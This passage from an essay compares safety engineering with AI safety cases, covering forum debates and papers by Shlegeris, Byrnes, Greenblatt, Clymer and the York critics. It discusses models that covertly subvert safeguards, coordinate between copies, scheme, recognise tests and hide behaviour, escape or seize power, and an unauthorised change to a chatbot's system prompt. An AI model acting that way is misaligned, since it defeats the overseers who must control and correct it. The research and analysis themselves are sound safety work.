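Safety engineers already distrust that calculation. Leveson objects to analysts who assume that safeguards fail independently, because one power cut can stop several subsystems and one round of cost-cutting can disable several safety features. An adversary is worse because it looks for these shared weaknesses. But the premise weakens methods that rely on failure rates, such as FMEA, which scores how often a cause occurs, much more than it weakens STPA, which does not consider likelihood. For example, it is unsafe for the pharmacy's chatbot to give a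 child an adult dose whether the cause is a bug or malice.

Adam Scholl replied to Shlegeris that people do not currently know how to stop AI systems becoming adversarial, but that this was "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain". Scholl thought alignment research had traditionally aimed to gain that skill. If it succeeded, a lab could write a safety case without having to reason about a hostile model. Shlegeris conceded that this was possible and admitted having assumed that researchers must analyse AI as an adversary. Shlegeris also agreed that the situation was horrifying compared with the care people take over aeroplanes.

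Shlegeris conceded only that AI need not be adversarial in principle, not that labs could stop worrying about adversarial behavior in the models they were building. Scholl did not explain how to acquire the missing skill. The disagreement affects whether a lab may consider itself excused from aviation's standards. If opaque and possibly hostile parts are a permanent feature of AI, the lab needs other methods and has some excuse for falling short. If they are a sign of immature engineering, the lab is more like an aircraft maker that does not yet understand what keeps its wings attached, and nobody would accept that as a reason to relax the standard.

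Commenters also argued about the third premise. One thought aeroplanes fail in simpler ways than AI, because AI failures depend on things like how stable a model's goals are and how easily people can detect ill intent. The reply was that "simple" described only the arrangement around the model, and that the work resembled guarding against a disloyal insider. Ryan Greenblatt recalled that Shlegeris had earlier suggested physical security as the closest comparison.

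Shlegeris's own research has more in common with safety engineering than the post might suggest. It often assumes that a model is always trying to subvert the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, coordinates perfectly with its other copies, and can limit its attacks to one occasion in 10,000. Shlegeris calls these assumptions conservative and doubts that most of the risk comes from models that meet all of them. The worst cases that nuclear engineers plan for, known as the "design basis", serve the same purpose, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the financial sector uses "design basis threats".

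Risk can also be calculated when the AI is an adversary. In a simplified model that Shlegeris uses, each attack can succeed, fail because the lab catches the AI, or fail without anyone noticing, in which case the AI can try again. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that the lab catches the AI, an AI that keeps trying eventually wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* at 1% and *c* at 20%, that is about 4.8%. Doubling *c* to 40% lowers it to about 2.4%. This calculation is close to the estimate of residual risk that Rogero wanted from the labs. But *s* and *c* are hard to measure, because a lab has to have people or models play the attacker, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard such red-teaming as weak evidence.

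Elsewhere on the same page, Shlegeris uses "safety case" as the name for the most cautious approach a developer might take, and usually takes it to mean a less than 1% chance that the developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment. So Shlegeris questions the comparison with aeroplanes but keeps the term as a label for a high standard. That 1% threshold is not especially strict by the standards of other industries. NASA, for example, limits the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 270, or about 0.4%.

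A commenter called William_S doubted that any safety case for advanced AI would be as trustworthy as the calculations indicating that the first nuclear test was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The reason is that the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the real risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear reactor, but reactor engineers can check their arguments against decades of operating experience.

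Other commenters defended the demand for evidence but not the comparison. Orpheus16 argued that companies would do more safety research and race less if they had to show that their risks were acceptable. Shlegeris answered that industries with high-stakes adversaries do not normally work this way, so nobody should present the proposal as standard practice. Seth Herd suggested requiring safety cases for existing models first, since those should be easy to write. The requirement would then be normal by the time AGI arrived, when companies could not meet it without real advances in alignment. Shlegeris expected competition, including between countries, to make it infeasible to delay AGI until those advances were made.

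Richard Ngo raised a problem with safety cases that is unrelated to neural networks. Legislators can require labs to take particular steps, which a regulator enforces, or to produce a safety case that satisfies the regulator. Ngo feared that the second approach would give the regulator too much freedom. It might not care about the most important dangers, and politicians could press it to approve a weak case in the national interest. Another commenter replied that any flexible regulation carried this risk, and Ngo answered that fixed rules were less exposed to it, at least once the law had passed.

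Ngo raises a real drawback of safety cases, but it is not specific to AI. It applies equally to offshore oil platforms, whose operators also write safety cases for a regulator. Fixed rules for AI have a drawback too, because legislators would have to know which steps make a frontier model safe.

An exchange like this is good evidence of the reasons particular researchers gave. It also records an author making a concession within a day or two of a claim, or at least in the same conversation, which published papers rarely show. It is weak evidence of how common the views are, because commenters on an alignment forum are self-selected and readers who find an argument too obvious or too foolish may not reply. One systems safety engineer has reported serious scepticism from AI organisations about whether the discipline applies to their work, but this is a single account and does not name the organisations.

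### A specification nobody can write

Achiam, who had recommended Leveson's book to Shah, sided with the engineers. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam urged alignment researchers to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, that set out how the AI should behave in various areas of application and how much error was acceptable.

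Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied as one of the smart people in question. Byrnes has worked on AGI safety since 2021 and was previously a physicist at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes did early feasibility studies at the firm and claims some familiarity with high-reliability engineering, but not expertise.

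Byrnes describes what colleagues did to make a device work the first time and asks whether anyone could do the same for an AGI that founds and runs companies.

| Practice | A sensor for a spacecraft | An AGI that runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| Know exactly what it should do | Report one measurement at fixed intervals, within stated limits for noise and drift | Invent products and methods that do not exist yet |
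| Know its surroundings | Expected temperatures, vibration and radiation | A world that other AGIs may have changed radically |
| Understand how it works | Models that predict overall performance from the tolerances of each component | No comparable understanding |
| Test it against predictions | Vacuum, centrifuge, heat and radiation tests, with measurements that match the models | Safe tests that differ greatly from real use |
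| Organise people to get it right | Careful staff, inspections, and analysis of faults and near misses | Companies that lack the culture and the time |

Byrnes concentrates on the first row. Suppose someone has an AGI as intelligent as a highly able person and wants to make $250 billion with it. Jeff Bezos made that much by starting Amazon, so the owner might tell the AGI to start a company too. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a detailed specification for a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. An AGI would be valuable because it could come up with ideas nobody had thought of, so its owner could not specify its work in advance.

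Byrnes then argues almost the reverse, that AGI needs the practices in the table. The Parker Solar Probe's sensor had to work on its first trip into the Sun's atmosphere because nobody could go and fix it. AGIs will likewise have a first opportunity to take power permanently, and they need to behave well when it comes. Byrnes knows of no other way to get a new system right the first time and calls the practices "the bare minimum". They would only turn a hopeless task into a very difficult one. If researchers cannot yet apply them to AGI, they have to find out how. Byrnes suspects that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but does not know how to write it.

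So Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than the quotations suggest. Byrnes rejects the long specification as a waste of time but accepts the standard it was supposed to help meet. The essay mainly criticizes OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI.

A commenter suggested to Byrnes that a specification could list what an AI must not do, as the law already does for human entrepreneurs. Byrnes had anticipated this, arguing that an AGI that obeyed only the letter of such a list would find loopholes, however long the list was, and that if it obeyed the spirit, the instruction not to do bad things would be enough.

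Byrnes underrates this answer. In their eight steps, Bloomfield and Rushby separate safety requirements from system requirements, which describe what a system should do. The Amazon example shows that nobody could write full system requirements for an AI entrepreneur, but leaves open whether someone could write safety requirements for it. A detailed list can also help someone with the best intentions, just as a conscientious pharmacist still needs a dosing table to avoid poisoning a child. Byrnes's stronger point is that no list, however long, makes an AGI follow it.

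Another commenter, drawing on Leveson, argued that an engineer need not specify everything a system does, only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which events outside the system's control could cause them. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, the engineer designs it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. This approach works well when someone can list the dangerous states. Listing them is much harder for a system that invents new things to do, but a hazard analysis that finds half of them is still worth having.

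Anton Troynikov suggested that engineers work on what they understand, the physical things an AGI needs to run. They could limit its computing power and electricity, and build a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to its data centre. Such a switch is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering. Troynikov acknowledged that people would still have to work out when to use it. It would also be of little use once copies of the AGI were running elsewhere. But engineers can build it without specifying the AGI's behaviour or understanding the neural network.

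Several people thought that more modest reliability would be worth having. One proposed making a language model resist certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time in a single response. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. Such a car may be very reliable there but fail at once in cold rain. Byrnes distinguished reliability, doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, continuing to do it when the situation changes, and thought language models were much better at reliability. Even with 99.99% resistance, a hundred hacks a day would succeed if attackers made a million attempts. A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems added that after about 99.9%, each further improvement requires much greater sacrifices, including having fewer features and adding them more slowly.

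Another commenter hoped that having many copies of an AGI would provide safety. If 99.9% of the copies were aligned, the others would be like dishonest employees, and institutions have long experience of building something dependable out of undependable people. Leveson's point about independence applies here too. Copies of one model share their training, unlike employees, who have different upbringings and loyalties, so a flaw that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all.

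Byrnes argues that gradual progress would not solve the problem either. In his comparison, someone who fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere learns little by first testing one with a tenth of its power, then one with a fifth. The comparison applies only to dangers that begin suddenly and are total from the start. When failures begin small, as with a chatbot's bad medical advice, a lab can learn from releasing models in stages.

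The most practical reply to Byrnes came from a commenter who largely agreed about AGI. The commenter wrote that much of labs' safety work on systems such as ChatGPT consists of writing a giant specification. It covers what the model should do if someone asks for a bioweapon, wants medical advice or asks whether it is conscious, and it grows as models improve. People who distrust abstract arguments about the future will expect the same approach to keep working. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior", so Achiam's employer does publish a document like the one Achiam wanted.

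However, Achiam also wanted tolerances for error. A description of good behaviour does not by itself supply these or show that a model behaves as described. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* discusses what evidence outsiders would need to judge whether a developer's models follow its specification, and gives an example that Dobbe or Leveson might have chosen. In July 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, or standing instructions, of xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok then made frequent antisemitic comments. The 20 August version of xAI's risk management framework still described no measures to prevent such changes.

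None of the three objections applies to that failure. An analyst could have drawn the network as one box, assumed it had no hostile intentions, left most of its behaviour unspecified, and still identified the risk by asking who could change the instructions and who would check the change.

### What the engineers had already granted

Byrnes was answering Achiam, and Shlegeris was addressing other AI safety researchers. Both warn against treating a learned system as if engineers understood its parts and could say exactly what it should do. Achiam came fairly close to the second part of this mistake, although the proposed specification was for various areas of application, not for an AGI free to do anything.

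Most of the safety engineers who criticised the labs did not assume that anyone understands in detail how a learned system works. Bloomfield and Rushby had conceded that engineers lack this knowledge, and they recommended guards because a guard reduces how much anyone has to understand about the system.

Their suggestion to take some representative uses of a general-purpose model through all eight steps is more open to Byrnes's objection, because people can only choose uses that somebody has thought of. The suggestion makes sense for a model that writes letters and answers questions about medicines, but makes much less sense for an AGI that founds companies.

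Dobbe accepts Byrnes's premise that engineers cannot derive requirements for a very general AI. Byrnes concludes that researchers must find a new way to meet the old standard, whereas Dobbe often prefers a simpler system. Economic incentives support Byrnes's prediction that companies will build AGI anyway. This does not undermine Dobbe's advice, because a hospital can still decline to buy AGI.

Rogero conceded that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for superintelligence. But probabilistic risk assessment is only one part of reliability engineering. In the essay that MIRI published, Rogero describes the field as also including failure analysis, maintenance planning, and the investigation of incidents and near misses. An investigator can learn a lot from a near miss without a complete specification or a theory of how the network works, if people report it and the logs are accurate.

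The best challenge to the engineers is Shlegeris's adversary, a capable model that conceals its intentions and searches for weaknesses in its safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby do consider people who attack a system, and they discuss safety and security together. Among the dangers an assessment should cover, they give hallucinations as an example of a fault inside the system and rogue users as an example of a threat from outside. Shlegeris's adversary fits neither category well. It would also test their favourite remedy. The pharmacy's dosing table stops a dangerous dose whether the chatbot is mistaken or lying, but it does not stop the chatbot from persuading a pharmacist to turn the check off.

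Rogero wrote about models that learn to recognise tests and hide what they do, and thought labs should stop work immediately. Byrnes does not explicitly call for a halt, but thinks that existing AI companies, and probably future ones, cannot do this kind of engineering and mostly do not want to.

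## How AI researchers borrowed the safety case and what they changed

Many AI researchers borrowed the safety case despite Buck Shlegeris's warning about adversarial models. In 2025, Shlegeris co-wrote one of their worked examples. Their papers define the method and give reasons for using it, so readers can compare it with the older practice.

### Three versions of the borrowed method

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues complained that earlier proposals asked developers for evidence of safety without explaining what it should look like. A Californian bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination". They proposed the safety case, which they described as a method already used in six British industries. They narrowed it to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to argue that the chance of a catastrophe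 during a fixed period of use is below a threshold such as 0.1%.

They modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Developers first describe everything they want to deploy and the setting it will run in. They list the outcomes they cannot accept, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) leaving the company's servers. They then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that customers allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service. Next they divide the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent and the program that monitors it, and argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. Finally, they ask what the subsystems could do together, because FMEA examines parts one at a time.

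The "system" here includes people, such as the contractors who review flagged outputs. This partly addresses Dobbe's complaint about definitions that cover only the software.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they explain by imagining a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Type of argument | The robber | The AI system | What is hard to show |
|---|---|---|---|
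| Inability | Is a baby who cannot walk | Is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | That the tests have not missed a hidden ability |
| Control | Is in jail | Could cause one, but safeguards prevent it | That the testers are about as good at finding ways round the safeguards as the model and its users |
| Trustworthiness | Is committed to obeying the law | Could cause one, but will not | That good behaviour in tests will continue outside them |
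| Deference | Is no threat, according to the manager of a security firm | Is safe, according to an AI adviser | That the adviser is honest and has good judgement |

An inability argument depends on proxy tasks. Testers cannot safely ask a model to develop a biological weapon, so they choose a harmless task that anyone able to develop one could also do, such as answering basic questions about the subject. A model that fails the proxy task should be unable to develop the weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to. The testers also fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not understand well when fine-tuning works, and that an advanced model might resist it.

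Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the table as models improved. In March 2024 they wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. That is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI has a model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so for cyberattacks it now has to argue from the lower rows. The arguments in those rows are less developed. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

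A second version, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in October 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also cite precedents, including nuclear power and aviation, but rely on them less. They argue that writing out an argument in full exposes its gaps, and they think a flexible method suits a technology for which nobody can yet specify the right safeguards. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and cite Leveson among the critics who say that safety cases can give false assurance.

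Their safety case consists of a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Their example objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example would be 10,000 times more permissive if the period of use were one year. Both figures are only illustrations, but both are explicit probabilities, which Khlaaf and Myers West could not find in the labs' frameworks.

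Buhl and colleagues also explain that, in a safety case, a lab would have to justify its frontier safety framework, not just report that it had followed it. The lab would do this by showing why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

Buhl and colleagues make one large change to the original in a footnote. A traditional safety case covers a given application in a given environment. They keep the phrase "operational context", but explain that for frontier AI it will often mean widespread release to many users who can do whatever they like with the model. An assessor therefore can't list the questions to ask about a general assistant, as they could for the pharmacy's chatbot.

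Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published a third version in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, it too draws on established writers on safety cases. It covers more of a model's development than the earlier two, and proposes, for example, a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It also lists open problems, such as which notation to use and what the main claim should be.

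### What the York engineers objected to

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place, surveyed thirteen documents by AI researchers and labs. They approve of the attempt to adopt safety cases and think the testing methods are rigorous, but they argue that AI researchers have left out so much that the justification for borrowing the idea may not hold. AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries use them successfully. If the AI version uses none of those industries' techniques, their success is irrelevant, and researchers should find another name for presenting evidence at release.

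The argument is sound but limited, because Buhl and colleagues had given reasons that do not depend on precedent. The precedent is also weaker than it looks. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins described the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor" and warned that the method risked a crisis of legitimacy. The main study of the effectiveness of safety cases drew only on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Departing from the traditional method may well be a mistake, but nobody can point to measurements of the harm it does.

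Feakins and colleagues' most important criticism is that the AI papers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it does nothing terrible when tested. Aircraft engines are safe to use, they write, because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not because the aeroplanes didn't crash in tests, which are one step among many. The AI papers rarely discuss earlier choices, such as removing information about weapons from the training data or deciding whether to build a model that reasons in a form people cannot read.

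The papers partly confirm this. Clymer and colleagues write that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and add only that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. But they count internal use as deployment, including using a powerful model to automate AI research, so their safety case can begin well before a public release. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if it no longer holds.

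The criticism fits Buhl and colleagues less well. They call deployment their "primary example", but they also mention safety cases for starting a training run and suggest that developers use the safety case throughout a system's life to decide what further safeguards it needs. Their illustrative case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses a system's whole life. They object to how little attention the stages other than deployment get, and they are right. Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument all concern what a trained model can or will do, not how its developers made it.

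Feakins and colleagues also report that a 2024 safety case template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including Buhl and Hilton, attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument linking the two. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed forty hacking exercises. A reader would still need to know why failing them means the model could not carry out a new kind of attack. The exercises may have been harder than the attack, or the testers may have given the model poor tools.

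Engineers worry about this gap in ordinary software too. Rushby's *Safety Cases for Certification* gives the example of a standard that requires a certain thoroughness of testing. If the standard does not state the argument, an assessor can't tell whether the result is meant to show that the tests were good or that the requirements were good. An engineer would also object to the claim about cyberattacks because "no risk" leaves no room for residual risk.

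If Feakins and colleagues describe the template correctly, this is a clear mistake, but it isn't typical of the founding papers. Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into five linked claims, including that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case must explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient.

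Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who wanted to change safety cases into risk cases so that assessors would look for possible failures. They propose a different arrangement, in which an independent group of experts writes the case against the AI system, the developer writes the case for it, and evaluators hear both, as in a trial. They want regulators to fund the opposing side so that at least as much expert effort goes into the case against the system as into the case for it.

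The ministry's rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether this proposal would work, although Clymer and colleagues should probably have mentioned it. Assurance engineers have a similar idea, the "countercase", which argues for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. The criticism that the paper covers risk cases only briefly is fair.

Feakins and colleagues say that Clymer and colleagues undermine the flexibility of safety cases by proposing to "concretise" them into hard standards.

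One of the paper's recommendations says almost exactly that, with the qualification "where appropriate". The fuller explanation is about the guidelines that regulators use to assess safety cases. An assessor's overall judgement may lack objectivity, so Clymer and colleagues also want clear requirements, each with a stated argument behind it. Their example from aviation is that a navigation system must be able to locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. They don't propose to abolish the individual safety case.

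Safety engineers have described the relationship between arguments and rules in much the same way. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* treats the committee that writes a standard as building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, usually without recording it. Mixing rules with arguments is also normal. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, recalls that the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire recommended both, and that Britain and Australia adopted both for offshore oil and gas. The proposal is therefore not a misunderstanding of safety cases, though Feakins and colleagues would be right to object if fixed rules arrived too early, since nobody yet knows which ones make a frontier model safe.

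**Misreading a defence standard.** In a 2025 paper, Dillon Bowen and colleagues argue that AI companies should report safety test results from both before and after they add safeguards. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper claims that under British defence standards of 1997 an evaluation need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". They reply that the Ministry of Defence keeps reviewing military equipment until it goes out of service, and that such continued review is among the most basic principles of safety engineering.

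Feakins and colleagues are surely right about the principle, but the ministry document they cite for it dates from 2024, so it isn't evidence of what a standard required in 1997. They also raise the possibility that Bowen and colleagues may have got the idea from AI researchers' safety cases rather than the ministry's. If so, Bowen and colleagues borrowed loosely from work that was itself a loose borrowing.

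Besides these five objections, Feakins and colleagues question Clymer and colleagues' decision to consider only catastrophes. They ask whether a badly specified goal for a model becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. In the standard terminology, whether something is a hazard does not depend on how severe the harm would be. Clymer and colleagues state the restriction openly, and it is a legitimate choice of scope. But a developer who ignores smaller harms could miss early signs of a larger one, much as an airline would if it investigated only crashes.

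Feakins and colleagues finish with their own example, whose main claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this claim they consider two hazardous events, one in which the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one in which it conceals aims that differ from its developers'. They argue separately about each event during development, during deployment and after deployment.

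The arrangement is better than a single test before release, but the example shares some of the faults of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise. Its main claim includes no probability. One of their examples of risk reduction is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of hidden aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. An engineer could accept a valve's remaining failure rate in this way, but a model could produce the same improvement merely by learning to recognise the tests, as Rogero feared.

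### Paper safety and the habit of arguing for it

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, raised two objections in 2025 that don't depend on how closely AI researchers have copied safety engineers' version of the safety case.

One concern is that labs won't manage to write the safety cases that matter. Greenblatt considered a case that would keep a company's total existential risk below 0.25% over its lifetime. If companies built AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work within four years, Greenblatt gave them less than a 20% chance of producing such a case. They would have to protect their models' weights against the most determined hackers of the most capable states and show that the models were not scheming.

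If the evidence against scheming turned out to be very encouraging, which Greenblatt thought about 15% likely, the estimated chance of scheming might fall to 3%. The developer would still need to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%, and Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40% chance that control measures could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without unacceptable sacrifices. On optimistic assumptions, AI assistants might add the equivalent of six years of research, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

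Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without a safety case, because a pause of many years would ruin them. In some circumstances, Greenblatt would not want a relatively responsible company to pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful competitors.

An engineer could accept all of this and still want the safety case. In an industry with a strong regulator, if a company can't write one, the plant doesn't open. Greenblatt's forecast is about companies that face no such regulator. It is a reason not to count on safety cases to stop them, but it is less informative about whether the method would help a company that wanted to know its own risks.

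The other objection is psychological. Greenblatt thinks that writing a safety case harms researchers' judgement, because it makes them argue that a model is safe. Greenblatt would prefer companies to collect evidence and publish reports on the risks.

Safety engineers have had the same worry for years, and the best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the verdict of the official review, led by Haddon-Cave, that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" which missed the key dangers. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the military had outsourced the work, which produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it clearly was not. People had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and they had left out the knowledge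 of those who operated it. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" was meant to make their writers look for danger.

Haddon-Cave and Greenblatt came from very different fields, but both wanted to replace a document about safety with one about risk. Changing the name doesn't necessarily make the document short, however. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* criticizes offshore safety cases for now running to between 400 and 800 pages, which very few of the workers they protect will ever read. Anthropic's first risk report was 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

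Leveson is more radical than Haddon-Cave and thinks regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe, whether it is or not, and that engineers who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that supports them because of confirmation bias. In testimony on offshore drilling, which the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

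Leveson and Greenblatt diagnose nearly the same problem, but Leveson wants engineers to find the hazards early and design them out, while Greenblatt wants good evidence about the risk of models that companies will probably release anyway.

Other safety engineers disagree with Leveson, whose *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) claimed that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator, replied that Leveson gave no source for this claim and that published North Sea data did not support it. Those data begin several years after the regime did, so they cannot show whether accident rates changed when it was introduced. Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is real, but said this is why British and Australian regulators challenge every safety case so rigorously.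 Wilkinson also quoted a 2003 review that found good support for the idea that safety cases helped companies identify hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing one.

Hobbs (2015) sided with Leveson in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no systematic bias in colleagues who worked with safety cases, and knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. Habli and colleagues found the worry about bias credible but rejected the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

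Feakins and colleagues read Greenblatt's objection as unintended support for their own view. They hold that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is really objecting to the AI researchers' version. This answers only part of the objection. Starting early helps because engineers can still change the design when they find a problem. But it doesn't stop them from wanting to conclude that the system is safe, and they may be more committed to that conclusion after three years than after three weeks. Feakins and colleagues themselves describe risk assessment as a way of arguing, to insiders and outsiders, that the system will be safe, which is the kind of reasoning Leveson criticizes.

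Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the March 2024 paper, has since given evidence for both sides. Clymer reported that thinking about safety cases improved their understanding of AI risk, particularly by drawing attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Clymer nevertheless came to think that risk reports were a better way to present the work in the near term, and that Americans should avoid the term "safety case" because they associate it with slow and burdensome regulation. Clymer's report of clearer thinking doesn't refute another researcher's prediction of bias, but an experiment could test both. For example, two teams could assess the same flawed model, one writing a safety case and the other a risk report, to see which found more of the flaws.

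### Changes the subject required, and mistakes

An open-ended scope was unavoidable for general-purpose models, but of all the changes, it weakens the safety case most. If hazards lie in the environment, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, a safety case for every environment at once has to leave out most hazards. Concentrating on a few catastrophes makes the task manageable, but it gives up the claim that the system is safe in the ordinary sense. A lab that publishes such a safety case should say so in its first line.

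Arguing from inability is not entirely new. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same type of argument when they say that a reactor cannot explode like a bomb. But the engineer knows from physics how much fissile material a bomb needs, whereas the AI developer has to infer what a model cannot do from a finite number of failed attempts.

AI researchers also had to treat accidents and attacks together, because a frontier model can cause the same disaster through an error, a malicious user or its own concealed aims. An argument that covered only errors would be of little use, and control arguments are a reasonable attempt to cover the rest. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that safety engineers would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case", which one AI researcher proposed.

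None of this justifies presenting evidence without an argument, or the idea that testing can stop once someone has a compelling case. AI researchers could also have said more about development. A lab cannot specify what a network will learn, but it chooses the training data, the order of the work and who can halt it. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. The reverse seems more plausible, because safety depends more on the people around a model when the model is poorly understood. OpenAI's recent call for safety documentation during training is closer to traditional practice.

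The AI researchers could not copy the regulator from a textbook. Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias depends on an official who is well paid, independent and able to refuse permission. Buhl and colleagues ask for outside reviewers, and Clymer and colleagues ask for a funded opponent, so both had noticed the problem. Without such people, a lab could follow every York recommendation and still produce a safety case as flawed as the one for the Nimrod aircraft.

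The papers do not explain why they depart from the original safety case. Clymer and colleagues cite both Leveson and Haddon-Cave on the weaknesses of safety cases, so they knew of the engineers' self-criticism, but it is unclear whether they knew what the Ministry of Defence had decided about risk cases. Buhl and colleagues list four limits on the scope of their paper. They give reasons for concentrating on frontier systems, on catastrophic risks, and on the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not for using deployment as their main example, which is the choice the York engineers most dislike. They may have thought deployment the most urgent decision, found it the easiest to explain, or never considered another example.

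## What interviews and citation studies show

Papers and forum posts record the views of people who cared enough to write them. Most people who work on ML products have never published an opinion about safety engineering, so they have to be asked. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. Their study is now dated because the interviews ended about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although the participants had already assessed some large language models.

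### Five minutes on each method

Eleven of the participants were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. They assessed, managed or studied the social and ethical risks of ML, such as a classifier that treats one group worse than another. Few built models, and none had expertise in safety or reliability engineering.

Most interviews lasted about an hour and began with the participants' current work. The interviewer then explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre, and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion, in which participants imagined using the method on an ML system they had already assessed. The interviewer alternated which method came first.

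Participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that they did rather informally. They also saw drawbacks.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Its ordered steps make people name causes, effects and controls, and some teams already did something similar | It starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and it places the model among other systems and institutions |
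| Drawbacks | It has no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system, and a model's functions are hard to separate | Feedback arrows can misrepresent social relations, it is hard to decide where the system ends, and staff would need more training |

One researcher said that a large model's functions are spread through it with no boundaries between them, which is close to Shah's complaint that a neural network has no levels an analyst can control. Other participants avoided this problem by listing either the product's functions (a food-tracking app logs meals and informs users) or the steps of making the model, from collecting data to deployment. FMEA allows both approaches, though neither covers the model's internals.

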